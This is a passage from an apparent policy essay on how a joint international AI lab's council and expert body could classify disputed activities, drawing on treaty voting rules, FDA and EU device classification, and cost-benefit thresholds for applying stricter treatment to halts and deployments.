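The Agreement formally reduced the Commission's influence, since one friendly state can no longer save a recommended plan, but the chambers restore much of that influence. Three of them have only four members each, and a two-to-two split is not a majority, so two states in the same small chamber can save a plan that the other 34 want to reject. One of these chambers represents the largest investors in seabed mining. The Agreement does not repeat the rule that excluded the sponsoring state, so an investor state in that chamber may need only one ally there to protect a plan it sponsors.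 The Commission decides by simple majority, so when all fifteen members vote, eight experts can determine whether the plan's supporters or its opponents need 24 votes.

A joint lab's choice of weight can decide a case in the same way. Suppose again that A, B and D, with 59 votes, support the trial with the doctors, and that the other members oppose it but do not try to halt it. Suppose also that overturning a ruling moves the activity to the other class.

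| Weight of the ruling | Experts rule it is not a deployment | Experts rule it is a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, with the council choosing the class by ordinary decision | Trial goes ahead | Trial goes ahead |
| Binding unless any one member vetoes it | Trial fails | Trial goes ahead |
| Binding unless 67 votes overturn it | Trial goes ahead | Trial fails |
| Final | Trial goes ahead | Trial fails |

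If the ruling is only advice, 51 votes are enough to ignore it, so the 67-vote rule offers no protection. A veto is worse because whichever side loses the ruling can reverse it. The outcome follows the experts' ruling only in the last two rows. If the ruling were final, the council could not correct an obvious mistake, so it is better for the ruling to bind unless a large majority overturns it on appeal.

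### Would different experts give the same answer?

Supporters of a technical body expect it to be faster, better informed and more consistent than a council. It can certainly meet more often than a body like the Seabed Authority's Council, which has to meet only three times a year, and few ambassadors could interpret a training log. But the American figures show that a specialist office is not always fast, and the evidence on consistency is discouraging.

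Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how much experts agree about the risks of biological research that somebody could misuse. They recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students, who each read descriptions of up to four real projects from a student competition, such as one that used insects to carry protective viruses to crops. The participants rated each project's risk from 1 to 5 and chose which of eight safety measures to recommend, from extra training to stopping the project.

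For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. Two experts who reviewed the same project agreed on only about 60% of the measures on average, which is barely better than chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.4 of the eight measures, and two experts picking at random at that rate would agree on about 58% of them, mostly on which to leave out.

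Experts would probably be more consistent in a joint lab than they were in the study. Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, and the reviewers worked alone and could not question the researchers. Judging risk also leaves more room for disagreement than applying a written definition. But the cases that reach a technical body will be borderline too, because the register office will have dealt with the easy ones. Even a panel that discusses its cases may have no member who holds a minority view. Two of the eight experts who reviewed the insect project would have stopped it. Greene and colleagues calculate that, if this reflects expert opinion in general, a random panel of five would have a 24% chance of including nobody who would stop the project. With fifteen members, the chance falls to about 1%.

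Enlarging the body makes its majority only somewhat more predictable. Suppose 60% of all qualified experts would call some activity a deployment. A majority of five experts chosen at random would rule the other way 32% of the time, and a majority of fifteen would do so 21% of the time. A standing body may still treat similar cases alike, because the same people hear them all, but a different fifteen might have ruled the other way on all of them. This dependence on who is appointed is another reason to require broad support for appointments.

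Greene and colleagues suggest several improvements that a lab could adopt easily. Each reviewer should form a view in private and state it before any discussion. Reviewers should have to explain on the form what harm they expect and how it would come about, so that others can see where they disagree. Points on which reviewers consistently agree should become rules, so that nobody has to assess them again. In a joint lab, such points could go straight into the register office's list of permitted work.

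### Objections to leaving it to experts

Some disputes that look technical are about policy. In 1999 a change in the law moved control of commercial satellites "and related items" from the Commerce Department to the State Department, and the two departments disagreed about what "related items" covered. A technical description of a satellite's parts could not have settled what Congress meant by the phrase. State put 33 requests on hold, and most were still open when GAO reported three years later. Meanwhile, some companies exported their space products through State and at least one through Commerce.

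The word "deployment" could cause the same problem. If the charter does not say whether use by the lab's own engineers counts, experts who answer the question are making policy, and their titles make it look like science. Petropoulos and colleagues had a similar worry about their lab's main board, and wanted politicians on it because a "politically neutral face" would open the way to backdoor influence. This worry is a reason to limit the experts' task, but it does not show that the council should classify everything. The experts can find the facts and apply the definition where it gives an answer. Where it does not, they should say so and send the question to the council, whose answer then becomes part of the definition.

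**Capture by the lab's staff** is harder to prevent. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of those have worked for a developer or hope to. Experts who spend every week with the lab's engineers may come to share their view of which rules are a nuisance. A ban on financial interests, like the Seabed Authority's, deals with only part of this. The blueprint's Scaling and Deployment Board, though well intended, could add to the problem because it would partly be checking its own work. It would help the executives write the lab's safety framework, share responsibility with the director of security for following it, and audit whether the lab had put it into practice. A technical body that classifies activities should not help to run them. It should have its own staff and budget, and its members should be barred from taking a job at the lab for some years after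 they leave.

The experts also depend on what the lab tells them. State considers only formally submitted information, and it generally accepts requests only from a product's manufacturer or an authorised representative, since the manufacturer usually knows the most about it. Members of the public have complained that they cannot use the procedure to report a product they think a company is exporting illegally, and State has replied that they should send a tip instead.

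The larger danger is that a case never reaches the body that should review it. Companies that think Commerce controls the export of their product can ask it for a classification, and Commerce is supposed to refer items with military origins or uses to State and Defense. Of the 12,457 requests it completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001, it referred 40. GAO identified another 253 that appeared to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral. In one case, a company obtained a classification that let it sell explosive detectors to most countries without a licence. State learned of this only because of a complaint from a competitor that had been applying for State's licences to export the same devices. Commerce rejected GAO's findings, and its officials said they had enough experience to classify items without help.

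A joint lab's register office might reason the same way, especially if each referral delayed a project by weeks. The technical body should therefore be able to examine any entry without a referral, and should regularly classify a random sample of the entries that the office passed as routine. Staff should also be able to write to it directly, because the engineers who build a model will often be the first to know that people outside the test group have started using it.

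## The rule that a disputed activity gets the stricter treatment

Until the technical body rules, the lab has to treat the activity as belonging to one class or another. Treaty drafters have faced a similar problem, because many international organisations require a larger majority for some decisions than for others. Their treaties often include a rule for when members disagree about which majority applies.

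### The treaty clauses

The most elaborate of these rules is in the Law of the Sea Convention, under the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*. The 1982 text gave the Seabed Authority's Council four ways of deciding. Questions of procedure took a simple majority, while questions of substance took two thirds, three quarters or consensus (the absence of any formal objection), depending on the subject. If there is a dispute about which of the four applies, Article 161(8)(g) requires the Council to use the one with the higher or highest majority, or consensus. The Council can decide otherwise only by meeting that same requirement. Suppose all 36 members vote, and they disagree about whether a proposal needs two thirds (24 votes) or three quarters (27 votes). The proposal then needs 27 votes, and so would a decision that 24 are enough.

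Article 159(8) contains a simpler version of the rule for the Authority's Assembly, where every member state has a seat. The Assembly treats a disputed question as one of substance, which needs a two-thirds majority, unless two thirds agree that it is procedural. The Chemical Weapons Convention (text published by the OPCW, which enforces it) has the same rule in Article VIII, and the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) has it in Article II. Both treaties apply it to a conference of all member states and to a smaller executive council.

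| Body | Procedural decision | Decision of substance | Disputed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Assembly | Majority of those voting | Two thirds of those voting, including a majority of members at the session | Counts as substance |
| Seabed Council, 1982 rules | Majority of those voting | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus | Takes the highest majority in dispute |
| Chemical Weapons Executive Council | 21 of 41 | 28 of 41 | Counts as substance |
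| Test-Ban Executive Council | 26 of 51 | 34 of 51 | Counts as substance |

A group with enough votes to set aside the default could usually pass its proposal under the stricter rule anyway. Setting the default aside is useful when some members oppose a proposal but agree that it belongs in the easier category. In the example council, C might vote against the forty-doctor trial but agree that it isn't a deployment. Under a clause like these, A, B, C and D could settle the trial's category with 73 votes, and A, B and D could then approve the trial with 59.

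None of the clauses specifies who can raise the issue or on what grounds, so a single state's objection may be enough. The United Nations' *First Committee, 46th meeting* (1979), the record of a negotiating session on the seabed rules, shows that delegates saw this danger. Mongolia's representative objected that using the higher majority to decide which category an issue belonged to would amount to "another veto". He counted five decision procedures in the draft, two of which served only to decide which of the others applied. The Soviet representative added that an issue less important to one group of countries might be a major one for others.

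These delegations and several allies wanted a single three-quarters majority for every substantive question, which would have left less to dispute. A joint lab could go further and use one threshold for everything, but then halts would be no easier to approve than deployments.

### What remains of the seabed rule

The 1994 Agreement, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities, partly met those delegations' wishes. It replaced the subparagraphs containing the two-thirds and three-quarters rules with a single rule requiring a two-thirds majority and no opposition to the decision from any chamber of the Council. It kept Article 161(8)(g), under which the Council chooses among four subparagraphs, although two of them no longer apply. The sensible reading is that the new two-thirds rule takes their place, since the Agreement requires states to interpret it and the Convention as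 a single instrument.

The cancelled subparagraphs also listed many of the powers that counted as matters of substance. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, pointed out that the Convention treats setting up a subsidiary body as substance, although most organisations treat it as procedure. The list supporting this reading was in one of the cancelled subparagraphs, so a state disputing the point today would have a better argument.

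The International Seabed Authority's rules of procedure add to the uncertainty. The Assembly's rules refer back to Article 159(8). The Council's rules restate the majorities but leave out the default for disputed questions. They also let the President decide points of order immediately, subject to an appeal that needs only a simple majority. A member could therefore raise a question's category as a point of order and try to have a simple majority settle it, which Article 161(8)(g) is meant to prevent. The Convention ought to prevail over the rules, but a joint lab's charter should explicitly rule out this tactic.

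### A similar rule in the Security Council

None of these clauses has decided a vote in any well-known case. The Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, so its conference and executive council do not exist yet. The closest rule with a record of use is in the United Nations Security Council. Procedural decisions there need nine of the fifteen votes, while any of the five permanent members can veto other decisions. A permanent member can also veto a proposal to treat a matter as procedural and then veto the underlying proposal, which diplomats call a "double veto". Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Eight points on ‘preliminary question’ or ‘double veto’*, call the first of these vetoes a firmly established practice.

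The category can decide whether a motion passes. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) counted 21 procedural votes between 1990 and 2017, of which 18 passed. In 17 of those 18, at least one permanent member voted against, so those 17 would have failed if the veto had applied.

Yet the double veto soon fell out of use. *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) reports no case after 1948. Members gradually stopped disputing that certain matters, such as adding an item to the agenda or inviting someone to a meeting, were procedural. Rulings in a joint lab might also reduce disputes if the register office adds each settled point to its lists.

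The Security Council has not always followed its own rule. The United Nations' *Article 27* describes a 1950 vote on inviting the People's Republic of China to a debate about Taiwan. The invitation received seven votes, the number then required, but two permanent members voted against it. Opponents argued that the matter wasn't procedural because China already had a seat on the Council, but the Council decided that the matter was procedural. In 1959 the Council's President maintained a similar decision over the Soviet Union's objection. A default is weak if the chair can declare that it doesn't apply, and Sievers and Daws think the 1959 case leaves some doubt about whether the double veto is still valid.

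### Why "the higher majority" would defeat a halt

In all these organisations, most votes on substance start something, such as a mining plan, an inquiry or a budget. Nothing happens if the vote fails, so requiring more votes makes action harder. But when a motion to halt an activity fails, the activity continues, so requiring more votes makes it easier for the activity to go on.

Suppose B, D and E, with 38 votes, move to stop a training run for 60 days. A halt motion needs 34 votes, so it passes. But A wants the run to continue, and argues that the motion is a budget decision because the delay will cost money. Under a clause copied from the Convention, the dispute raises the threshold to 51, and the motion fails. B, D and E would also need 51 votes to restore the threshold of 34. Any member could do this to any halt motion, so in practice the lab would have no easy way to halt an activity.

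While an activity's classification is in dispute, the lab should apply whichever treatment restrains the activity more, regardless of the majority each treatment requires.

| Question in dispute | Default to the higher majority | Default to more restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Does an existing halt cover this activity? | No clear answer, because no vote is pending | The halt covers it, so the work waits |
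| Is this activity a deployment? | It needs 67 votes | It needs 67 votes |
| Is this motion a halt motion? | It needs 51 votes, so with 38 the work continues | It needs 34 votes, so with 38 the work stops |

The two wordings clearly agree only about deployments, so a drafter who has deployments in mind could easily miss the difference.

The stricter treatment should apply only to the part of an activity that is in dispute. In the example of the two training runs of 0.6 × 10^27 operations each, only the combined total exceeds the limit in the council's halt. The first run can therefore go ahead, but the second has to wait until someone with authority decides whether to add the two together.

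Stricter treatment is also not always safer. If the council halts work on Model 4 and members dispute whether the halt covers tests for dangerous capabilities, stopping the tests would leave the lab knowing less about a model it already has. The charter should therefore list work that the rule cannot stop, including security, monitoring and any safety tests already on the register. Limiting the exception to registered tests prevents a team from relabelling its project as safety work after the halt.

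### What a halt motion may contain

A default that favours restraint gives members even more reason to label their motions as halts. A charter can remove most of that reason by allowing a halt motion to stop work but not to redirect money or computing power.

Under this rule, C, E, F, G, H and I, with 41 votes together, could not use a halt motion to cut a project's computing budget by nine tenths. They already had enough votes to halt the project, but its money would stay in its budget. Its booked computing time would also stay reserved unless members reassigned it with 51 votes. Without that protection, a member with a competing project could vote for a halt and then take the freed machines.

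The conditions on a halt need a similar limit. A motion may let a halt end early if engineers fix a named fault in the halted work, but it may not keep the halt in place until the lab builds a data centre in C. If a motion contains both a halt and an unrelated demand, the council should vote on them separately. The Seabed Council's rules let a member ask for a vote on each part of a proposal, but if another member objects, the council votes on whether to allow this. A joint lab should require its chair to separate the parts. No drafting can prevent C from voting for a halt and privately asking for a data centre in return for ending it.

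Halts also need a time limit, and the seabed rules show how one can go wrong. The Seabed Council can issue emergency orders suspending operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under the 1982 text, an order needed three quarters of the votes and lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus, so one member could end it by objecting. A single friendly state could also block the rejection of a mining plan that the Authority's experts had recommended. These rules made a lasting halt much harder to obtain than an approval.

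The 1994 Agreement cancelled the subparagraph that contained both the three-quarters rule and the 30-day limit. An emergency order now appears to need the general two-thirds majority, with no chamber opposed, and to have no automatic expiry. It is still hard to obtain because, as Wolfrum noted of the Council's decisions on substance, three members of a four-member chamber can block it.

A joint lab can keep a time limit without requiring consensus by making an extension an ordinary decision. The charter has to specify this, because the default is to treat a disputed extension as a halt motion. It should also count a new halt of the same work soon afterwards as an extension, or the sponsors could pass the original motion again.

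### A model clause

With the example council's thresholds, a charter could set out the rule as follows.

1. A halt motion stops a described class of work for up to 60 days. It may not move money or computing power, or set conditions unrelated to the halted work. An extension, or a new halt of the same work within six months, needs 51 votes.
2. Any council member may dispute the class of an activity or motion by written notice to the register office. The notice must identify the facts and the rule on which the dispute depends. The technical body may also open a dispute.
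3. Five of the technical body's experts, drawn by lot, may dismiss a member's notice within two days if all five agree that it has no arguable basis.
4. From the notice until the dispute ends, the lab must apply the treatment that restrains the activity more. Depending on the dispute, it must treat a halt as covering the activity, the activity as a deployment, or the motion as a halt motion.
5. Work that has not begun must wait. The lab must suspend outside access to a model at once, and other work in progress after two days unless the experts dismiss the notice. A halt that the council has passed takes effect on its own terms. Security, monitoring and safety tests already on the register continue.
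6. The technical body must issue a draft ruling within 10 days of the notice and a final ruling within 15. If it does not, paragraph 4 continues to apply and the council must meet within seven days to decide the class.
7. The dispute ends when the experts dismiss the notice, when a final ruling takes effect, when the council decides the class, when the activity obtains the approval that the stricter class requires, or when everyone who joined the dispute withdraws.
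8. Other members may join a dispute within five days of the notice. Once it has ended, nobody may dispute the same activity again without new facts.
9. The chair may not settle a dispute over class as a point of order.

### Who can start a dispute

Paragraph 2 lets one member start a dispute, because one member's staff may be the only ones to notice a problem. The alternative is to require several members, as the Seabed Assembly does, with a larger group for a longer delay. One fifth of its members can postpone a first vote on a matter of substance once, for up to five days. One quarter can ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of judges, for an advisory opinion on whether a proposal conforms to the Convention, which postpones the vote until the judges answer. In a council of nine, these thresholds would be two and three members.

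A lab more worried about obstruction could require two members to support a notice. But the number of supporters is a poor guide to a notice's quality, since two allies can make a frivolous argument as easily as one state can.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a single state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another state, but it must give the information behind its concern. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither state can take part in that decision, and the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection.

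Paragraph 3 follows this approach but has experts screen the notices, since few members of a council of nine have no stake in the outcome. If the charter expressly allows testing by named staff, the experts could dismiss a notice filed on the ground that the twelve evaluators' test is a deployment. They should let through a notice about engineers who use the model to write training code, unless the charter settles that case too.

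Requiring all five panel members to agree before dismissing a notice stops the filter from becoming an early ruling on the merits. A larger panel is also less likely to leave out everyone who sees some basis for the argument. If three of fifteen experts see some basis, a panel of three drawn by lot would include none of them 48% of the time, and would then dismiss the notice. With a panel of five, the figure falls to 26%, or to 8% if five of the fifteen see some basis. By contrast, Sievers and Daws write that the Security Council has never required a permanent member to give convincing grounds for claiming that a matter isn't procedural.

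### What happens while the experts decide

Paragraph 5 treats activities differently because waiting harms some more than others. A training run that hasn't started loses only time. A run in progress can usually save a checkpoint and resume from it, but restarting is a nuisance, so the team gets two days in which the experts may dismiss a weak notice. Outside access has to stop immediately because, in the meantime, a harmful answer could reach a patient or somebody could copy the model. If the forty doctors are already using the model when a member files a notice, they lose it that day, so the trial's plan should include instructions for carrying on without it.

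When members dispute whether a motion is a halt or an ordinary decision, the example council should normally vote on it first and classify it afterwards. The Security Council sometimes does this when settling whether a matter is procedural, because the result may make the question irrelevant. In the example council, the classification affects the result only if the motion receives between 34 and 50 votes. The motion by B, D and E, with 38 votes, would stop the training run while the experts considered A's objection. If they agreed with A, the run could restart once their ruling took effect.

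### Deadlines and repeated disputes

The Seabed Convention's timetable for reaching consensus can take 31 days, which would be too slow for deciding which vote a disputed activity falls under. The Council's President has 14 days to determine whether anyone would formally object to a proposal, then three days to convene a conciliation committee, which has another 14 days to report. Wolfrum notes that a decision requiring consensus fails if the committee cannot find a proposal that everyone accepts.

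The specimen training run is due to start on 10 March. Suppose a member files a notice on 9 March arguing that the council's halt covers it. Under the model clause, the experts must rule by 24 March, so the dispute delays the run by up to two weeks. Under the Convention's timetable, the committee might not report until 9 April, 31 days after the notice, and the run itself takes only 20 days. If the run could go ahead during the dispute, it would finish before the committee reported.

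Experts will sometimes miss their deadline, as the State Department's export office did in most of the cases GAO examined. Under paragraph 6, the stricter treatment continues after a missed deadline, so supporters of a trial gain nothing by delaying the ruling. Opponents might benefit from a delay, which is why the case goes to the council within a week.

A team that thinks it has enough support can ask for a deployment vote without waiting for a ruling. If the trial gets 67 votes in favor, its class no longer matters. The team can also withdraw the entry and declare a plan without the disputed feature.

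Without paragraph 8, opponents could prolong a delay by taking turns disputing the same activity. If nine members each filed a notice as the previous dispute ended, they could hold up the activity for 135 days, longer than the 112 days of the specimen run. The Seabed Assembly prevents similar delays by allowing its five-day postponement only once for each question. However, the lab's rule must allow for new facts, because a trial that adds outside users after a ruling is no longer the activity the experts classified.

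## What the stricter default costs and when it pays

Most disputed activities will probably turn out to belong in the looser class, and the stricter default delays all of them. The default is worth having only if it prevents more harm in the remaining cases than the delays cause. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis, and their method works for a lab too.

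### The basic test

Let D be the cost of wrongly applying the stricter rule, which is mostly lost time. Let M be the cost of wrongly applying the looser one, such as the harm from a model that the council would have refused to deploy. If p is the probability that an activity belongs in the stricter class, the stricter rule has an expected cost of (1 − p)D and the looser rule has an expected cost of pM. The stricter rule is better when pM exceeds (1 − p)D, which is the same as

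p > D / (D + M).

With D = 1 and M = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. With M = 4, it is 20%. The claim that the trial with forty doctors is a deployment is at least plausible, so it would pass either threshold. The claim that testing by twelve staff evaluators is a deployment might pass only the 2% threshold.

The test is a version of one by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good (*The threshold model revisited*). *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to apply it to tuberculosis. The calculated threshold was around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. This may be because doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about one caused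 by untreated disease.

A council's intuitions could be wrong in either direction. Members may hesitate to stop a colleague's project over a 3% risk, or fear blame for a bad release much more than for a delay that nobody outside the lab notices. They should therefore estimate D and M for each kind of activity before a dispute begins.

A single threshold will not suit every activity. In one study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors were asked about hypothetical hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The probability of tuberculosis at which they would start treatment was 3.4% for an unstable patient and about 80% for a stable one. A lab should set a much lower threshold for applying the stricter default to the release of a model's weights than to a training run it can pause.

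### A year of disputes

Suppose, using invented figures, that members dispute 200 activities in a year and 10 of them belong in the stricter class. Each activity wrongly restricted causes a loss of 1 (D), and each one wrongly placed under the looser rule causes a loss of 50 (M). If the lab always applies the stricter rule, it wrongly restricts 190 activities and loses 190. Always applying the looser rule leads to only 10 mistakes, but a loss of 500.

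Suppose a technical body correctly classifies 90% of harmless activities and 90% of the others. It wrongly restricts 19 harmless activities, at a cost of 19, and wrongly clears one of the 10 others, at a cost of 50. The total is 69, which is 121 less than the cost of always applying the stricter rule. That saves about 0.6 per case across 200 cases, so the body is better than the stricter default if each review costs less than that.

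| Assumption changed | Always strict | Always loose | Technical body, before its own expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 500 | 69 |
| M is 4 | 190 | 40 | 23 |
| M is 200 | 190 | 2,000 | 219 |
| 2 activities belong in the stricter class | 198 | 100 | 30 |
| 40 activities belong in the stricter class | 160 | 2,000 | 216 |
| The body is right 70% of the time | 190 | 500 | 207 |
| The body catches 99% of the stricter class but clears only 80% of the rest | 190 | 500 | 43 |

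M matters most because its plausible range is wide. A lab can estimate the cost of a month's delay from its payroll and computing bills, but nobody knows whether a wrongly permitted deployment would cost 4 times as much or 4,000 times. If M is 4, the looser rule does better than the stricter one. If M is above 171, the experts do worse than the stricter default even if they work for free, because the one dangerous activity they wrongly clear costs more than they save by correctly clearing 171 harmless ones.

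Experts also do worse than the default if they are only 70% accurate, and the poor agreement among biosecurity reviewers suggests that 90% may be optimistic for borderline cases. If M is much larger than D, experts should classify an activity as strict when in doubt. This partly makes up for their inaccuracy, as the last row of the table shows, even though they will make more mistakes in total.

Some disputes are not worth reviewing. Pauker and Kassirer added two more thresholds, and a test is useful only if the probability lies between them. With D = 1 and M = 50, these thresholds are about 0.2% and 15% for a review that is right 90% of the time and involves no loss of its own. Below 0.2%, the activity is so unlikely to belong in the stricter class that even a ruling that it does would probably be wrong. Above 15%, the lab should apply the stricter rule even after a favourable ruling, because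 the chance that the activity belongs in the stricter class is still more than 2%. If each review involves a loss of 0.3, the range narrows to about 0.9% to 10%.

The figure of 69 leaves out the loss from waiting for a ruling. If a 15-day wait causes a loss of 0.2 per activity, the 171 harmless activities that the experts correctly clear lose about 34 in total, and a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.43. The lab could avoid that loss by letting disputed work continue during the review, but then the nine activities that the experts correctly restrict would also continue for 15 days. Letting work continue is better only if each of those nine does less than 3.8 of harm in that time. A training run inside the lab might meet that condition, but a release of weights would not.

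### What a member with two votes can block

The calculation so far treats disputes as honest disagreements, but members may also use them as a tactic. Suppose a charter lets any one member trigger the default, requires 67 votes to lift it, and sets no deadline for a ruling. Members A, B and D, with 59 votes, want to start a training run. Member I, with 2 votes, argues that an existing halt covers it, and the other five members abstain. The supporters are eight votes short of lifting the default, so member I can block the run with 2 votes for as long as the dispute lasts, even though a halt needs 34.

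Member I has very little influence over a normal halt vote. The other eight members can vote in 256 combinations, and I's votes change the outcome in only six, for instance when B and C support a halt with 32 votes. The stricter default gives I much more power over any activity that a halt arguably covers, and it is often arguable whether a halt covers a new kind of work.

The better remedies limit who can start a dispute or how long it can last. Letting 51 votes lift the default would not work, because A, B and D could then avoid a deployment vote on the forty-doctor trial.

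A higher trigger would force member I to find an ally, but it would also exclude some genuine disputes. With M at 50 times D, missing one genuine case is as bad as wrongly restricting 50 harmless activities. If a two-member trigger excluded one genuine dispute in the example year, it would have to prevent more than 50 of the 190 unfounded ones to be worthwhile. A trigger of 34 votes would stop small minorities from blocking work, but members with that many votes can already impose a halt.

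**A limit on disputes** has a similar cost. If each of the nine members could file four notices a year, there would be at most 36 disputes. Choosing 36 of the 200 at random would catch only about two of the 10 genuine cases, and missing the other eight would cost about 410. Members would choose better than chance, but a team could wait until its critics had used up their notices. Counting only notices that the experts dismiss as having no arguable basis against the limit would be safer, because a member with good arguments would never run out.

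Short deadlines interfere least with genuine disputes. Under the model clause, an objector can delay an activity for 15 days, or 22 if the case goes on to the council. An objector can still time a notice to disrupt an important launch, but cannot stop the work indefinitely. These limits hold only if the experts keep up with their cases.

### When disputes arrive faster than rulings

Suppose the technical body can rule on four cases a week, just enough for 200 disputes a year, or an average of 3.85 a week. Opponents of a new model then file extra notices, raising the number of disputes to six a week for ten weeks. In that time the body receives 60 cases and decides 40, leaving a backlog of 20, so a new case then waits five weeks. The wait in the queue alone exceeds the 15-day deadline from about the fifth week.

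Recovery takes far longer than the flood. Once disputes return to their usual rate, the backlog shrinks by only 0.15 cases a week, so clearing it takes about two and a half years. If the body could decide five cases a week, the same flood would leave a backlog of ten, which it would clear in about nine weeks. A little spare capacity therefore matters more than you would expect from the average workload. The body could also decide similar disputes together and take the most urgent first.

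The model clause sends late cases to the council, which helps with one or two but not with 20. A charter could instead make the default expire if nobody has ruled after, say, 60 days. Expiry would stop I from blocking work by filing many notices, but a team could then file many borderline entries, wait for the experts to fall behind, and gain the looser class for all of them.

If 20 unresolved cases expire and 5% of them belong in the stricter class, the expected loss is 50, compared with 19 if they all stay restricted. Expiry has the lower expected loss only if M is less than 19 times D, so it is unsuitable for deployments but may be right for small training runs.

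### When a late ruling favours the applicant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under a version of this rule. A company with a "combination product", such as a syringe prefilled with a drug, may not know whether the FDA will regulate it mainly as a drug or as a device. The company can ask for a ruling, and its request must recommend an answer. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA has 60 days to rule and give reasons. If it misses the deadline, the company's recommendation becomes final, and the FDA can change it only with the company's consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

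The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2024 fiscal year lists 11 rulings, all on time, and the FDA also issued its eight rulings for 2023 on time. The State Department's export office was late in most of the cases that Congress's auditor examined. The FDA loses control of the decision if it is late, whereas a delay at the export office hurts the exporter.

A comparison within the FDA is more informative, because the same office also answers informal requests about classification. Its goal is to answer these within 60 days, but the company's answer does not take effect if the office is late. In fiscal 2024 the office met that goal for 74% of its 39 informal assessments. The deadline for formal requests probably helps the office answer on time, although informal requests can include far more material than the 15 pages allowed in a formal one.

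The deadline has not made the typical ruling quick. Formal rulings took a median of 60 days in fiscal 2024, compared with 45 for informal assessments and the 36 that the FDA reported for formal rulings in fiscal 2007. The office also controls when the 60-day period starts, because the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, counts from the date the FDA files the request. In fiscal 2024, the office found 34 of 48 requests too incomplete to file. This check keeps the office from having to rule on vague requests, but an office could also use such a check to postpone difficult cases.

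This default is tolerable because a mistake rarely puts an unchecked product on sale. A company that wins because the FDA is late still has to meet the requirements for the class it chose. In a joint lab, however, a late ruling that the forty-doctor trial is not a deployment could remove the only vote required before the model reaches users.

### What unnecessary strictness costs

The FDA uses the opposite default for a new type of medical device, which automatically starts in class III, the strictest of three classes, however small its risk. The company can ask to move it to a lower class through the procedure described in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021), and the FDA must decide within 120 days. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III, and the company generally cannot sell it without full approval.

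In the 1997 act that also set the 60-day rule for combination products, Congress created this route out of class III because full approval wasted money on devices that did not need it. When the FDA grants a request, the lower class applies to all devices of that type, and later companies can rely on the decision. A joint lab could likewise reduce the burden of its own stricter default by applying each ruling to later activities of the same kind.

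*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to enter a device market spent 7.2 months longer in approval than those that followed, an increase of 34%. By a rough calculation, the delay cost more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so the delay was not simply the time needed to examine something unfamiliar.

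The stricter default may do harm beyond delaying projects. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device that the FDA had deregulated with types it had not, and found that deregulation increased both the quantity and the quality of new technologies, especially among small and inexperienced firms. A Cato Institute brief of the same title, based on that study, reports that deregulation can also make products safer, and puts the benefits lost to current rules at up to $55 billion a year. A lab that counts only delayed projects will underestimate D because it leaves out the ideas its engineers never propose.

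These studies support lighter rules for types of product that the regulator has already judged not to need the stricter ones. They are weaker evidence for loosening rules on an activity that no one has examined yet. A regulator can also withdraw a bad device more easily than a lab can recall a model's weights.

### The strictest applicable class

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which covers medical devices, contains a principle that resembles the stricter default but applies to a different question. Under Annex VIII, if several classification rules apply to the same device because of its intended purpose, the device goes in the highest class that any of them gives. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa, the second lowest of four, but it belongs in class III if those decisions could cause death. A model that advised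 doctors on drug interactions might therefore be in class III, the highest class.

The principle settles which rule prevails only after somebody has decided that several apply. The manufacturer first decides which rules apply, according to the European Commission's *Medical device classification*. If a "notified body", the independent organisation that certifies riskier devices, disagrees, a national authority decides under Article 51, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*. A joint lab should copy the principle into its register, so that an activity fitting both a routine entry and a deployment entry counts as a deployment. It would still need a default for disputes about whether an activity fits the deployment entry.

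High risk classes also create work for reviewers. When the EU's current medical device rules took effect, there were too few notified bodies to certify devices, and lawmakers later extended the transition periods. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would put some devices, including some software, in lower classes. The Commission argues that several requirements are disproportionate to the risk and may lead small firms to delay or withdraw products.

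The proposal also sets a timetable for disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies. The national authority would have 30 days to send a draft decision to the other member states, which would then have 30 days to object. If none raised a substantiated objection, the authority would decide within 90 days of receiving the dispute. Otherwise, an expert panel would have 30 days to advise and the authority another 30 to decide, so the process could take 120 days, or longer if the authority asked the panel to clarify its advice. Negotiations continue, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

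### Choosing a default for each activity

| Condition | Favours the stricter default | Favours the team's own classification |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong loose ruling | Irreversible | Small, or easy to reverse |
| Later checks | None before outsiders use the model | Another review can catch a mistake |
| Cost of waiting | Low | High |
| Who benefits if the experts are slow | The team | Opponents of the work |
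| Information in the entry | Incomplete or hard to verify | Complete and already checked |

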